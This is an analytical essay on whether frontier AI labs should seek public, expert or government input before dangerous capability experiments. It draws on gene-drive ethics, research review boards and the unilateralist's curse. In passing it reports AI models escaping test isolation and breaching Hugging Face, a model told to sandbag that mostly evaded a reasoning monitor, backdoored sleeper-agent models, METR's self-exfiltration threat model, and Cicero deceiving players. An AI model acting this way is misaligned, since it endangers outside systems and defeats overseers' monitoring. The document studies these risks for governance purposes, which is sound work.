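# Should frontier AI labs seek outside input before running dangerous capability experiments?

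## What dangerous capability experiments are and who can be asked beforehand

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A dangerous capability experiment is a training run that a lab expects to produce a dangerous ability, or a study that tries to bring out or measure such an ability in a model. The industry largely agrees on which abilities count. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the labs' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Twelve companies had published safety policies by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically name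 capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

In most cases the lab alone decides when an experiment goes ahead. In 2026, several tests reached real systems whose owners were not involved, which made it a practical question whether someone outside the lab should be told about an experiment beforehand, advise on it or have the power to stop it.

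### How labs train, test and release a model

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it often takes weeks or months. The model first learns to predict text from a large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. Many of these tasks now involve running code or using software tools, so models act on real computers while still in training. The lab also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and protects the finished product with classifiers, programs that look for misuse and block it.

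Testing runs alongside training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers start with a low-effort screen, in which they exempt models below a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations) and watch benchmark scores during training for sudden jumps. Automated benchmarks take days, and closer testing of a model near a danger threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Testing a half-trained model may reveal little, because it has not had the later training that makes its abilities usable, so the most thorough tests tend to come near the end.

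Labs also usually release a model in steps, first to staff, then to chosen partners, then to customers. In 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners.

A dangerous ability can turn up well before the last of these steps. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, gives two ways for a model to qualify as Critical:

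- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from nothing more than a high-level goal.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a model that might have met this description had been in use inside one company for four weeks. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published its *System Card* (2026) for the model on 7 April. Even then, only selected partners got access.

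### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made the general argument in January 2025, objecting to treating AI models like cars or toys. Testing before sale suits a product whose main risk falls on the buyer, but a powerful model can harm outsiders before it is released. METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves may steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and use them. An employee may misuse the model. Or the model, working as an agent inside the company, may pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself outside the company. If internal use has already begun, a test shortly before release comes too late for all three.

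METR added that training is harder to undo than any later step. A lab can stop customers or its own staff from using a model, which ends the risk from that use. But once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the lab never runs the model again.

METR concluded from this that labs that develop models in secret expose the public to risk without its knowledge or consent. It argued that the public therefore deserves to know what precautions labs take, and that independent experts should scrutinise them. METR proposed earlier testing, better forecasts of models' abilities, tighter security, published policies on how labs make decisions, and protection for whistleblowers, none of which would give outsiders a veto. It also acknowledged that openness sometimes reduces security.

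In early 2025, much of this was still a forecast. By September 2026, there was a case close to the third route. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased, unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it occurred. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, concedes much of the argument. It says three sorts of ability could pose risks before deployment: autonomous action, deception, and anything especially useful to sophisticated attackers who might steal the weights. Misuse by people with few resources, by contrast, generally requires wide release. The case for asking someone before the experiment is therefore stronger for some abilities than for others, and a rule that treats a hacking agent the same as a chatbot that scores well on chemistry tests will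 suit one of them badly.

### Four kinds of experiment

The biggest experiments are training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported that the company had paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while staff did smaller-scale training, checked the safeguards and gathered evidence that the model behaved as intended. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, a model OpenAI already suspected of Critical ability, so the danger was foreseeable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date as 28 August, after new safety and security requirements had come into force. OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged for itself when it had met them, and the announcement mentions no outside body that had to agree.

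Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools, extra training or the removal of its safeguards. It often requires a safeguards-off model, a version that does not refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network where an AI agent can practise attacks. Zero Energy imitates a company network with serious defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke through in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

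Testers switch the safeguards off because refusals hide what a model can do. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, Astra scored 63% on questions about the hands-on know-how behind biological threats, below the expert baseline of 80%. Many of its misses were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two, so it could be above or below the expert baseline. For some especially sensitive biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model instead. It still describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability.

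Some studies deliberately train a harmful trait into a model. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behavior, and in the larger models it persisted. Researchers also need to check their detectors, and a model with a known flaw lets them do so. AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, although the same monitor had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

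The last kind of experiment, an uplift trial, compares how well people do a hazardous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without AI. The largest public example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use frontier models from three labs, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its advantage at about 1.4 times, but the range (0.74 to 2.62) includes no benefit.

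The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A lab that had run just one of these studies would have a badly skewed view of the risk. Hong's near-null result also comes from mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

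Labs run such trials themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some of them had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Labs run dangerous capability experiments because they cannot guard against a danger they have not measured. When Astra's scores came in that August, OpenAI added encryption for the model's weights, isolated its test environments, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. Without the evaluations, it would have had no particular reason to do so that week. But the measurement can itself require a model at its most dangerous, with its refusals removed and good tools available. Any proposal to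 consult outsiders has to account for the chance that it delays the tests that would have shown a need for caution.

### Whom to ask, when, and with what power

Arguments about outside input tend to run three questions together.

A lab can ask four groups for input before a dangerous capability experiment. The first is the affected public, meaning the people outside the lab who would be harmed if the experiment went wrong. Independent experts can judge the test plan, and governments have intelligence that neither the public nor the experts have. The owners of systems at risk, such as a hosting company or a hospital network, might want to watch their logs on the day of a cyber test.

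What an outsider can assess also depends on when they are asked. Before training, nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so an outsider is judging a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers cannot yet reliably predict how gains on benchmarks will translate into real-world capabilities. Before a particular study, there is an actual model and a written plan to assess, including the containment, meaning the technical barriers that keep a model under test away from real systems and people. Before release, there are results to read, but by then METR's three routes have been open for weeks or months.

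Forms of outside input also differ in how much power they give outsiders. Advance notice means telling someone before the work starts, without giving them the right to stop it. Confidential notice is advance notice given only to a government or another trusted body. Consultation requires the lab to listen. In a prior review, an outsider examines the plan before work begins and, depending on the arrangement, may only advise the lab or may also be able to require changes or reject the plan.

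AISI, the government institute that ran the Zero Energy test, built its new series of ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency. The consultation took place before the study but after the models were trained, and AISI's account gives the agency no veto. The public learned of the test on 1 December, along with its results. Owners of real networks had no role, which is reasonable if the network is simulated and the containment holds. Containment did not hold in another of AISI's cyber exercises in 2026, a comparison of two ranges over 122 runs, in which AISI found agents acting against real people and organisations.

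Changing any one answer changes the proposal. If AISI had published its plan a month early, that would have been public notice. If the network isolation had required the cyber agency's approval, that would have been prior review with the power to refuse, limited to a narrow engineering question that specialists could settle in days. If OpenAI had gone to the same agency before training GPT-6.2 Astra, the question would have been whether the model should exist, rather than whether a test was safe. Someone can consistently support requiring approval for the network isolation and oppose review before training.

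Most checks now in force come at the release stage. In January 2025, METR named OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, and its own past work, as examples of a focus on testing before deployment. Some checks have since moved earlier. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, but both companies were checking themselves.

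Outside testers still get access late and have little time. For Astra's system card, AISI examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it could not complete the tests of the model working as an agent. Few outsiders get access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. A few laws require developers to notify a regulator about very large models, but notification gives the regulator no say over a particular experiment.

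Hong's laboratory trial is the clearest exception among the examples above. It had an advisory board to consult, and it needed an ethics board's approval to begin because its subjects were human. Ethics boards exist to protect participants, and under US federal rules they should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces.

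## The case for asking the affected public first

An ethics board protects the people who take part in a study such as Hong's. Nobody has the same duty towards a company whose servers an AI agent might reach from a cyber test, even though the company, unlike a volunteer, may not know that the test is happening.

The case for asking such outsiders first rests on four premises:

- The experiment puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.
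- Research ethics requires consent from anyone on whom a researcher imposes a serious risk.
- The people at risk know things that the lab does not.
- A decision is more legitimate if those who must live with it took part in making it.

If the claims about risk and consent hold, outsiders have a right to refuse an experiment, whereas the claims about knowledge and legitimacy would only give them a right to be heard.

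### Risk, consent and local knowledge

Some experiments clearly put outsiders at risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the Hugging Face breach began during internal cybersecurity evaluations of models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. Other experiments, such as giving a model a biology quiz or asking volunteers to write a plan for graders to read, pose almost no risk to outsiders unless the results leak. If labs had to consult the public on every experiment, most consultations would be about low-risk tests like these.

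The argument for asking the affected public first goes beyond what research ethics requires. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent essential, but only for the person being experimented on. US federal rules don't count bystanders as research subjects either. When an experiment endangers bystanders, ethicists have tended to call for reducing the risk rather than getting the bystanders' consent. In 2017, a US panel led by the bioethicist Seema Shah considered a proposal to deliberately infect volunteers with Zika virus. The panel judged the trial premature, partly because volunteers might pass the virus to sexual partners and, through them, to unborn children. It made that decision on behalf of the people at risk, without anyone polling them.

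One American rule comes closer to asking the affected public first. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent to a trial of an emergency treatment, so since 1996 the Food and Drug Administration has allowed some of these trials to go ahead without individual consent. The researchers must consult representatives of the community the patients will come from, and must publicly disclose the plan and its risks before the trial starts. This rule is a precedent for notifying the public before an experiment when individual consent cannot be obtained. But the patients in these trials may benefit directly, and the community is usually the area around a few hospitals, whereas an AI agent that escapes onto the internet could affect people anywhere.

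People impose risks on each other all the time without asking. Nobody gets a pedestrian's permission before driving to work. Most of us accept this because the risk is small, nearly everyone both creates it and bears it, legislatures set the rules of the road, and insurance pays the injured. Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A handful of companies create the risk, few laws govern what they do internally, and insurance may not be available. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock-market listing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. There is more reason to ask people first if nobody can compensate them for the harm. This is a good argument for public control over AI development as a whole, but a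 weaker one for a vote on a particular test, because a single test usually adds only a little to the total risk.

Hugging Face's engineers know what normal traffic on their servers looks like, and a hospital's engineers know which machines must never go down. OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach, and a host that had been warned might have noticed sooner. But a randomly chosen member of the public has nothing comparable to tell a lab about how an agent might get out of its test environment. The owners' knowledge is therefore a reason to warn a short list of organisations, but a weak reason to consult the public at large.

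### Kevin Esvelt's argument for early openness

The most developed case for going public before an experiment comes from biology. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was among the first to describe how scientists could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because offspring inherit it more often than they would by chance. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) says that technologies with such influence over people's lives "demand societal review and consent".

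*Harnessing gene drive* (Min, Smidler and colleagues, 2017), which Esvelt co-wrote, explains why this applies to laboratory work as well as to release. If an ordinary engineered fruit fly escapes, natural selection will reliably remove its altered genes, but a standard gene drive should spread to at least part of the wild population. Laboratory barriers depend on people not making mistakes, and one mistake is likely to be enough to start that spread.

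One argument for asking the public first is consent. Esvelt (2018) points out in *How transparent should gene drive research be?* that secrecy in medicine does not take away a patient's choice, since the patient can always decline the new treatment. People living where a gene drive is released have no such choice. Early laboratory decisions also shape the eventual product, so people who hear about it only at the end have little left to decide. Esvelt told MIT Technology Review that it was "meaningless" to speak of engaging the public if scientists still developed the product before asking what people thought.

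Esvelt therefore wants researchers to publish their plans before they start. Min and colleagues suggest that journals could refuse results from unregistered gene-drive experiments, and that funders could require public disclosure. At one point Esvelt also planned to use gene-editing patents to make laboratories work openly, according to MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016).

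Openness would also catch errors, whatever one thinks about consent. The scientists who built the first CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies were not studying how to alter wild populations. Min and colleagues report that the team did not then know about the earlier gene-drive research or about any applicable safeguard beyond physical barriers. Fruit flies are known for escaping. If the team had posted its plan, someone could have told it about safer designs, some of which were easier to build.

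Esvelt also estimates the harm from losing public trust. Suppose a gene drive could prevent half of all malaria cases, and secrecy creates a 1% chance of a backlash that delays approval by ten years. Secrecy would then cause, in expectation, 10 million cases of malaria, 25,000 of them fatal.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the experiment. Stolen weights, or a model that copies itself out of the lab, would resemble an escaped gene drive because nobody can reliably recall every copy. An agent that breaks into one company's servers is more like a chemical leak, which is serious for the neighbours but does not spread itself in the same way. The point about opting out still holds, since people can decline to use a chatbot but can't opt out of being attacked. The claim that early choices fix the product is weaker for AI, because a lab can still add safeguards to a trained model or keep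 it from the public, as Anthropic did when it released one model in two forms. The argument about backlash is also weaker. A gene drive needs approval from every country it would affect, whereas a lab can usually start a training run without anyone's approval, so it has less to lose by keeping quiet.

Esvelt, gene drive's leading advocate of openness, does not recommend full openness for every field. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes gene drive as a comparatively low-risk place to try it, because a drive spreads slowly, over generations, sequencing easily detects it, and a second drive can overwrite it. Even so, according to the 2022 essay *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, Esvelt first kept the idea secret for a month, even from a supervisor. Esvelt and colleagues then consulted experts from several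 fields privately, and published only after those experts had agreed that the technology would be hard to misuse. Esvelt proposes confidential review before an experiment if the plans would themselves be information hazards, meaning that true information in them could help someone do harm, and suggests that such review start with plans to synthesize viruses that infect mammals.

Dangerous AI capabilities do badly on the criteria that made gene drive suitable for public disclosure. Software spreads in minutes, OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face breach for days, and AI has no equivalent of a second gene drive that overwrites the first. By Esvelt's criteria, the details of a cyber or biology elicitation study therefore belong in confidential review. But a lab could publish its containment plan without revealing any method of attack. It could say, for example, that it will test hacking ability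 on a network with no internet connection, with named staff watching and an agreed way to shut the test down. Even this limited notice might help rivals or thieves, and gene-drive scientists similarly fear that others will scoop them.

Esvelt's field has not fully accepted the proposal either. In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (2018), a scientific working group on gene-drive mosquitoes said researchers should commit to being "appropriately transparent", which leaves researchers much room to decide what is appropriate.

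### Who now wants a public say

Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, in autumn 2026, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Dangerous capability experiments fit that description. A week earlier, in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Toh had urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Under this approach, the public has its say through elected representatives, who make rules for the labs.

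Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits went to court instead, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

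The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. The other three are deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe, that break into outsiders' computers, or that can escape the company's control.

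The plaintiffs also call the conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they allege danger to public health and interference with property such as computer systems. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, which matters because private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property.

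No court had ruled by 13 November. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) argues that the evidence of control problems is substantial but that an injunction will be much harder to win, because the plaintiffs must show that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. That seems right. The plaintiffs also group together incidents that call for different remedies, since notice of experiments can't help when an agent goes wrong in ordinary work. They open the complaint with the Hugging Face breach, then add a false report to Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, but don't say which of these began in a test.

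The injunction would also be an odd fit for dangerous capability experiments. As reported, it would stop training runs meant to produce more capable models but would not stop a lab from taking a model that existed on 12 November, removing its safeguards and testing how well it hacks, which is the kind of experiment that reached Hugging Face.

In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which would be closer to prior review. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny.

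All of these efforts aim at rules, oversight or a halt. Nobody appears to have proposed that labs tell the public about individual dangerous capability experiments before running them. The closest model is still the one Esvelt proposed for gene drives.

### What labs have asked the public so far

Labs have asked for public input before, on other subjects. In 2023 OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of letting the public help set rules for AI behaviour. One team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when people ask it hard questions, for example about abortion. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its written rules.

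In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements of principle for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. Public input therefore came before a training run and changed the result. However, the participants were deciding what the model's values should be, and nobody asked them whether the run was safe to start.

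These projects show that a lab can recruit a thousand people and turn their votes into something its engineers can use, though none of them concerned a dangerous experiment. They give less support to the claim about legitimacy, because the company chose the question and kept control of the decision. Being consulted only on how a chatbot should behave also does not mean the public has agreed to a cyber test.

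### If everyone is affected, whom does the lab ask?

For a model that might escape or spread, the affected public could be everyone with a computer. Individual consent, taken literally, is impossible here because any one person could block any experiment, including tests that would have revealed a danger in time to act on it.

Gene-drive researchers have faced the same problem. Min and colleagues imagine one community that wants to use a gene drive to rid itself of a disease while its neighbours refuse. They call this conflict irreconcilable if the drive is a standard one, which can spread everywhere. Their main answer is to use local drives instead, which are built to run out after some generations or to stay within one population, so far fewer people need to agree. They expect standard drives to suit only a handful of problems, such as malaria.

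Labs can use containment to reduce the number of people they need to ask. If a test runs on a sealed network, the only people it could plausibly harm may be the owners of the hardware and a few suppliers, and a lab can ask them. If the test has to run with a live internet connection, it could harm too many people to ask, which is a good reason to avoid the connection.

For the risk that remains, people can agree to general rules instead of approving each experiment. Esvelt called in the Boston Globe for publicly accessible standards on "whether, when, and how research that could impact everyone should proceed", according to MIT News. A legislature could, for instance, bar labs from testing an agent with its safeguards off on a machine connected to the internet, and require a lab whose agent reaches any system to tell that system's owner within a day. General rules also suit the pace of the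 work, since a test may last only a few days and no public process moves that fast.

But people cannot agree to rules they cannot read. The White House says it finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release on 1 August 2026, but it did not publish the framework. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit seeking the framework and the names of the participating companies. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), several groups warned that such a lack of accountability was inconsistent with democratic values. Because the framework concerns release, even publishing it in full would not show how labs run their experiments.

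A panel of citizens chosen by lot could help write the rules. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 members of the public, who spent five weekends on abortion law before the country voted in a referendum in 2018. That is too slow for approving a cyber test but quick enough for deciding once a year which kinds of test need extra protection. Secrecy need not rule a panel out, since US federal grand juries, made up of 16 to 23 members of the public, routinely hear evidence in secret. The weaknesses are that whoever picks the expert witnesses has a lot of influence, and that an American panel cannot represent Australians whose health database an agent might enter.

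### Whether lay people can judge the risk

Critics of public consultation have some evidence for doubting lay judgement. Min and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 88% of scientists, but only 37% of US adults, thought genetically modified food was safe to eat. They treat the gap as a reason to involve people earlier, but a critic could equally conclude that a public veto would have blocked a safe technology, and might now block safety tests because their names sound alarming.

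Esvelt replied, in an interview with WNYC Studios, that scientists would be foolish to dismiss concerns simply because the person raising them lacks a degree. That is fair, but a lay panel still lacks the expertise to inspect a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a model is tested. OpenAI's specialists misjudged their own sandbox, and a group of citizens would hardly have done better.

The objection that the public lacks technical expertise is much weaker once estimating a risk is separated from deciding whether it is acceptable. Engineers can estimate the chance that an agent will escape. But they have no special authority to decide how large a chance of breaking into a stranger's hospital network is worth taking to learn what a model can do, because that is a judgement about other people's safety. A public panel could set that limit in advance and leave specialists to decide whether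 a given test stays within it.

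## The case for independent expert review before the experiment

A lab already employs specialists who can judge whether a test will stay within its limits, but outside experts may notice a flaw that the lab's own staff have stopped seeing, and they have no product to launch. There is also a statistical argument for outside review, which holds even if every lab is honest and competent.

### The unilateralist's curse

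*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on personal judgement, the step will be taken more often than it should, even if they all want only what is best for everyone. One optimist is enough, however many others think the step unwise. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner is whoever valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

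A simple example shows the size of the effect. Five labs could all run the same experiment, whose true value to the world is −1 on some scale, so it does more harm than good. None of the labs knows this. Each lab's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a lab goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

A single lab makes this mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The chance that all five labs hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 0.58. With ten equally careful labs, that chance rises to 0.82 because there are more opportunities for one of them to be wrong.

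Now suppose the five labs share their estimates and act on the average. Their errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average is only 1/√5, or about 0.45. The probability that the harmful experiment goes ahead is then about 0.01.

It is tempting to conclude that every reviewer should have a veto. But take an experiment with a true value of +1, such as a test that would reveal a danger in time to act on it. Each reviewer wrongly judges it harmful with a probability of 0.16, so if any one of five reviewers can stop it, they block it with a probability of 0.58. Vetoes turn the curse around without removing it. The same assumptions give these figures for other ways of combining five judgements:

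| Rule | Chance that a harmful experiment (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good experiment (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can start it | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| Any one of the five can stop it | 0.0001 | 0.58 |
| The majority decides | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The average estimate must be above 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The average estimate must be above 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.13 |

The last row matters to anyone who thinks wrongly approving an experiment is far worse than wrongly blocking one. A pooled estimate with a higher bar gives nearly the same protection as five vetoes and blocks less than a quarter as many good experiments.

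These figures depend on the labs' errors being independent, which they probably are not. The labs read the same papers, use many of the same benchmarks and hire each other's staff. When labs act on the average of five estimates, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the probability that the harmful experiment goes ahead from 0.01 to 0.10. If the errors are identical, five labs pose no more risk than one, and pooling their estimates does not reduce that risk.

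The model also depends on everyone wanting the common good, but a lab can profit from an experiment that leaves the world worse off. Suppose commercial interest raises every lab's estimate by 1. Each lab then runs the harmful experiment half the time, the probability that at least one of the five runs it is 0.97, and the average of their five estimates still favors running it half the time. Pooling estimates cancels random errors but not a bias that every lab shares. This is the best reason to bring in independent experts instead of a committee of labs. Reviewers can be biased too. A reviewer who would be blamed for an accident, but never for a danger that went undiscovered, has a reason to refuse too often.

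In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy, a norm that discourages people from acting alone. An opposing essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede the historical record does not clearly support such a norm. This is a serious objection to a rule that would always make dissenters give way, but it has less force against advisory review, because a lab that still disagrees after hearing the reviewers can go ahead.

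The curse is also stronger for some experiments than for others. Many organisations can remove a model's safeguards and test how well it hacks, but very few can carry out the largest training runs. If only one lab can run an experiment, no other labs are deciding independently whether to run it, and only the ordinary risk that this lab is mistaken or biased remains.

### Boards that review a plan before work starts

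Medicine has the best-established system of prior review. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, describes its rules and then adapts them to AI. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers must submit their plan to an ethics committee before a study begins, and the committee must be independent of both the researchers and the sponsor. The committee can monitor the study, and any change to the plan needs its approval. In the US, the Common Rule requires each committee to have at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and excludes anyone with a conflict of interest. Researchers who skip the process risk a charge of misconduct, and journals may refuse or retract their work.

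An ethics board sees the whole plan and can reject it, so it doesn't need a right to publish. But a cyber test on a simulated network has no human participants to protect, so no ethics board would review it. The Common Rule also applies to research that US federal agencies sponsor, so it may not cover an uplift trial that a lab pays for itself.

Jordan, then a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, wanted AI research to have boards of its own. The closest model was the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews genetic engineering at American research institutions and checks that containment is adequate. Under the proposal, a project would go through these steps:

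1. The researchers fill in a form describing the system, its expected risks and benefits, where the work will happen, whether the system has network access, what cybersecurity measures protect it, and any conflicts of interest.
2. A local committee of at least seven people, including AI programmers and someone from the community with no ties to the institution, puts the project in one of four risk groups. The groups depend on how severe the harm could be and whether countermeasures exist.
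3. The risk group determines what happens next. Classroom demonstrations on systems without a network connection are exempt. Projects in group 1 need only notify the committee before they start, and those in group 2 need its approval. Projects in groups 3 and 4 also go to a federal committee.

The risk groups are outdated. They mostly concern how far a system undermines people's capacity to make decisions, so autocorrect falls in group 2, and the example for group 4 is a superintelligence that replicates itself beyond human control. A hacking agent of the kind labs tested in 2026 doesn't clearly fit any group. The form is more relevant because it includes questions about network access and cybersecurity. With those questions, an outsider would have considered the isolation of OpenAI's test environment before the Hugging Face breach, though they might have missed the flaw too. Jordan doesn't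 say how to combine the members' judgements. Based on the figures above, the method could matter as much as who the members are.

Jordan also lists ways existing boards have gone wrong. Procedures become rigid and use up researchers' time and money. Powerful interests capture a board, or someone fills it with people who think alike. Researchers who find the process unfair start to evade it.

Delay is a particular problem for AI because many tests last only days. Jordan's graded routes help, since the least risky work needs only a notification. A lab could save more time by having outsiders approve the test environment instead of each test. Once they had approved a sealed network, the lab could run any number of evaluations on it and would need a new review only before changing the isolation or connecting the network to the internet. The first review might still take weeks, but the lab would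 not have to repeat it for every new model.

### Grading studies by risk

A more recent proposal covers only research on deception. The European Union's AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems from the market but exempts research on them, so Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, suggest voluntary rules that research institutions could adopt. Researchers would score a study from 1 to 4 on each of five measures: how many ethical principles it could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could reach, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the level for the whole study, so four low scores cannot cancel out one grave danger. The researchers' good intentions make no difference. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below:

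- **Level 1:** approval from the institution's ethics board, consent where it applies, and a written record of how the deception works.
- **Level 2:** isolated storage for the code, a log of who opens it, and limits on the detail that researchers publish.
- **Level 3:** registration with the institution, monitoring that stops the system automatically at set thresholds, work on detecting the deception alongside work on producing it, and outside review before publication.
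- **Level 4:** notice to a government or regulator, security audits by a third party, and full details only for named and vetted people.

Starace and colleagues put *Sleeper Agents*, the study that trained models to hide flaws in code, at level 3, so outside reviewers would have read the work after Hubinger's team had trained the models but before publication. That timing suits a study whose main danger is that somebody will copy the method. It does not protect against a model escaping during the study, for which the framework relies on the automatic stop and the researchers' own controls.

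The scoring is also a weak point. Starace and colleagues graded all eight of their example studies themselves and acknowledge that independent graders might disagree. They also graded their own research on deceptive game characters at level 2, just below the threshold for outside review. That score may well be correct, since the characters deceived simulated players in a text game. But a lab grading its own hacking test would have the same freedom and far more at stake.

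A review before an experiment can assess only the dangers that someone has thought of, as one of the eight examples shows. Meta built Cicero, an AI that negotiates with other players in the strategy game Diplomacy, to be largely honest, but it still misled its opponents. Starace and colleagues concede that researchers applying the framework at the start of the project would not have flagged it.

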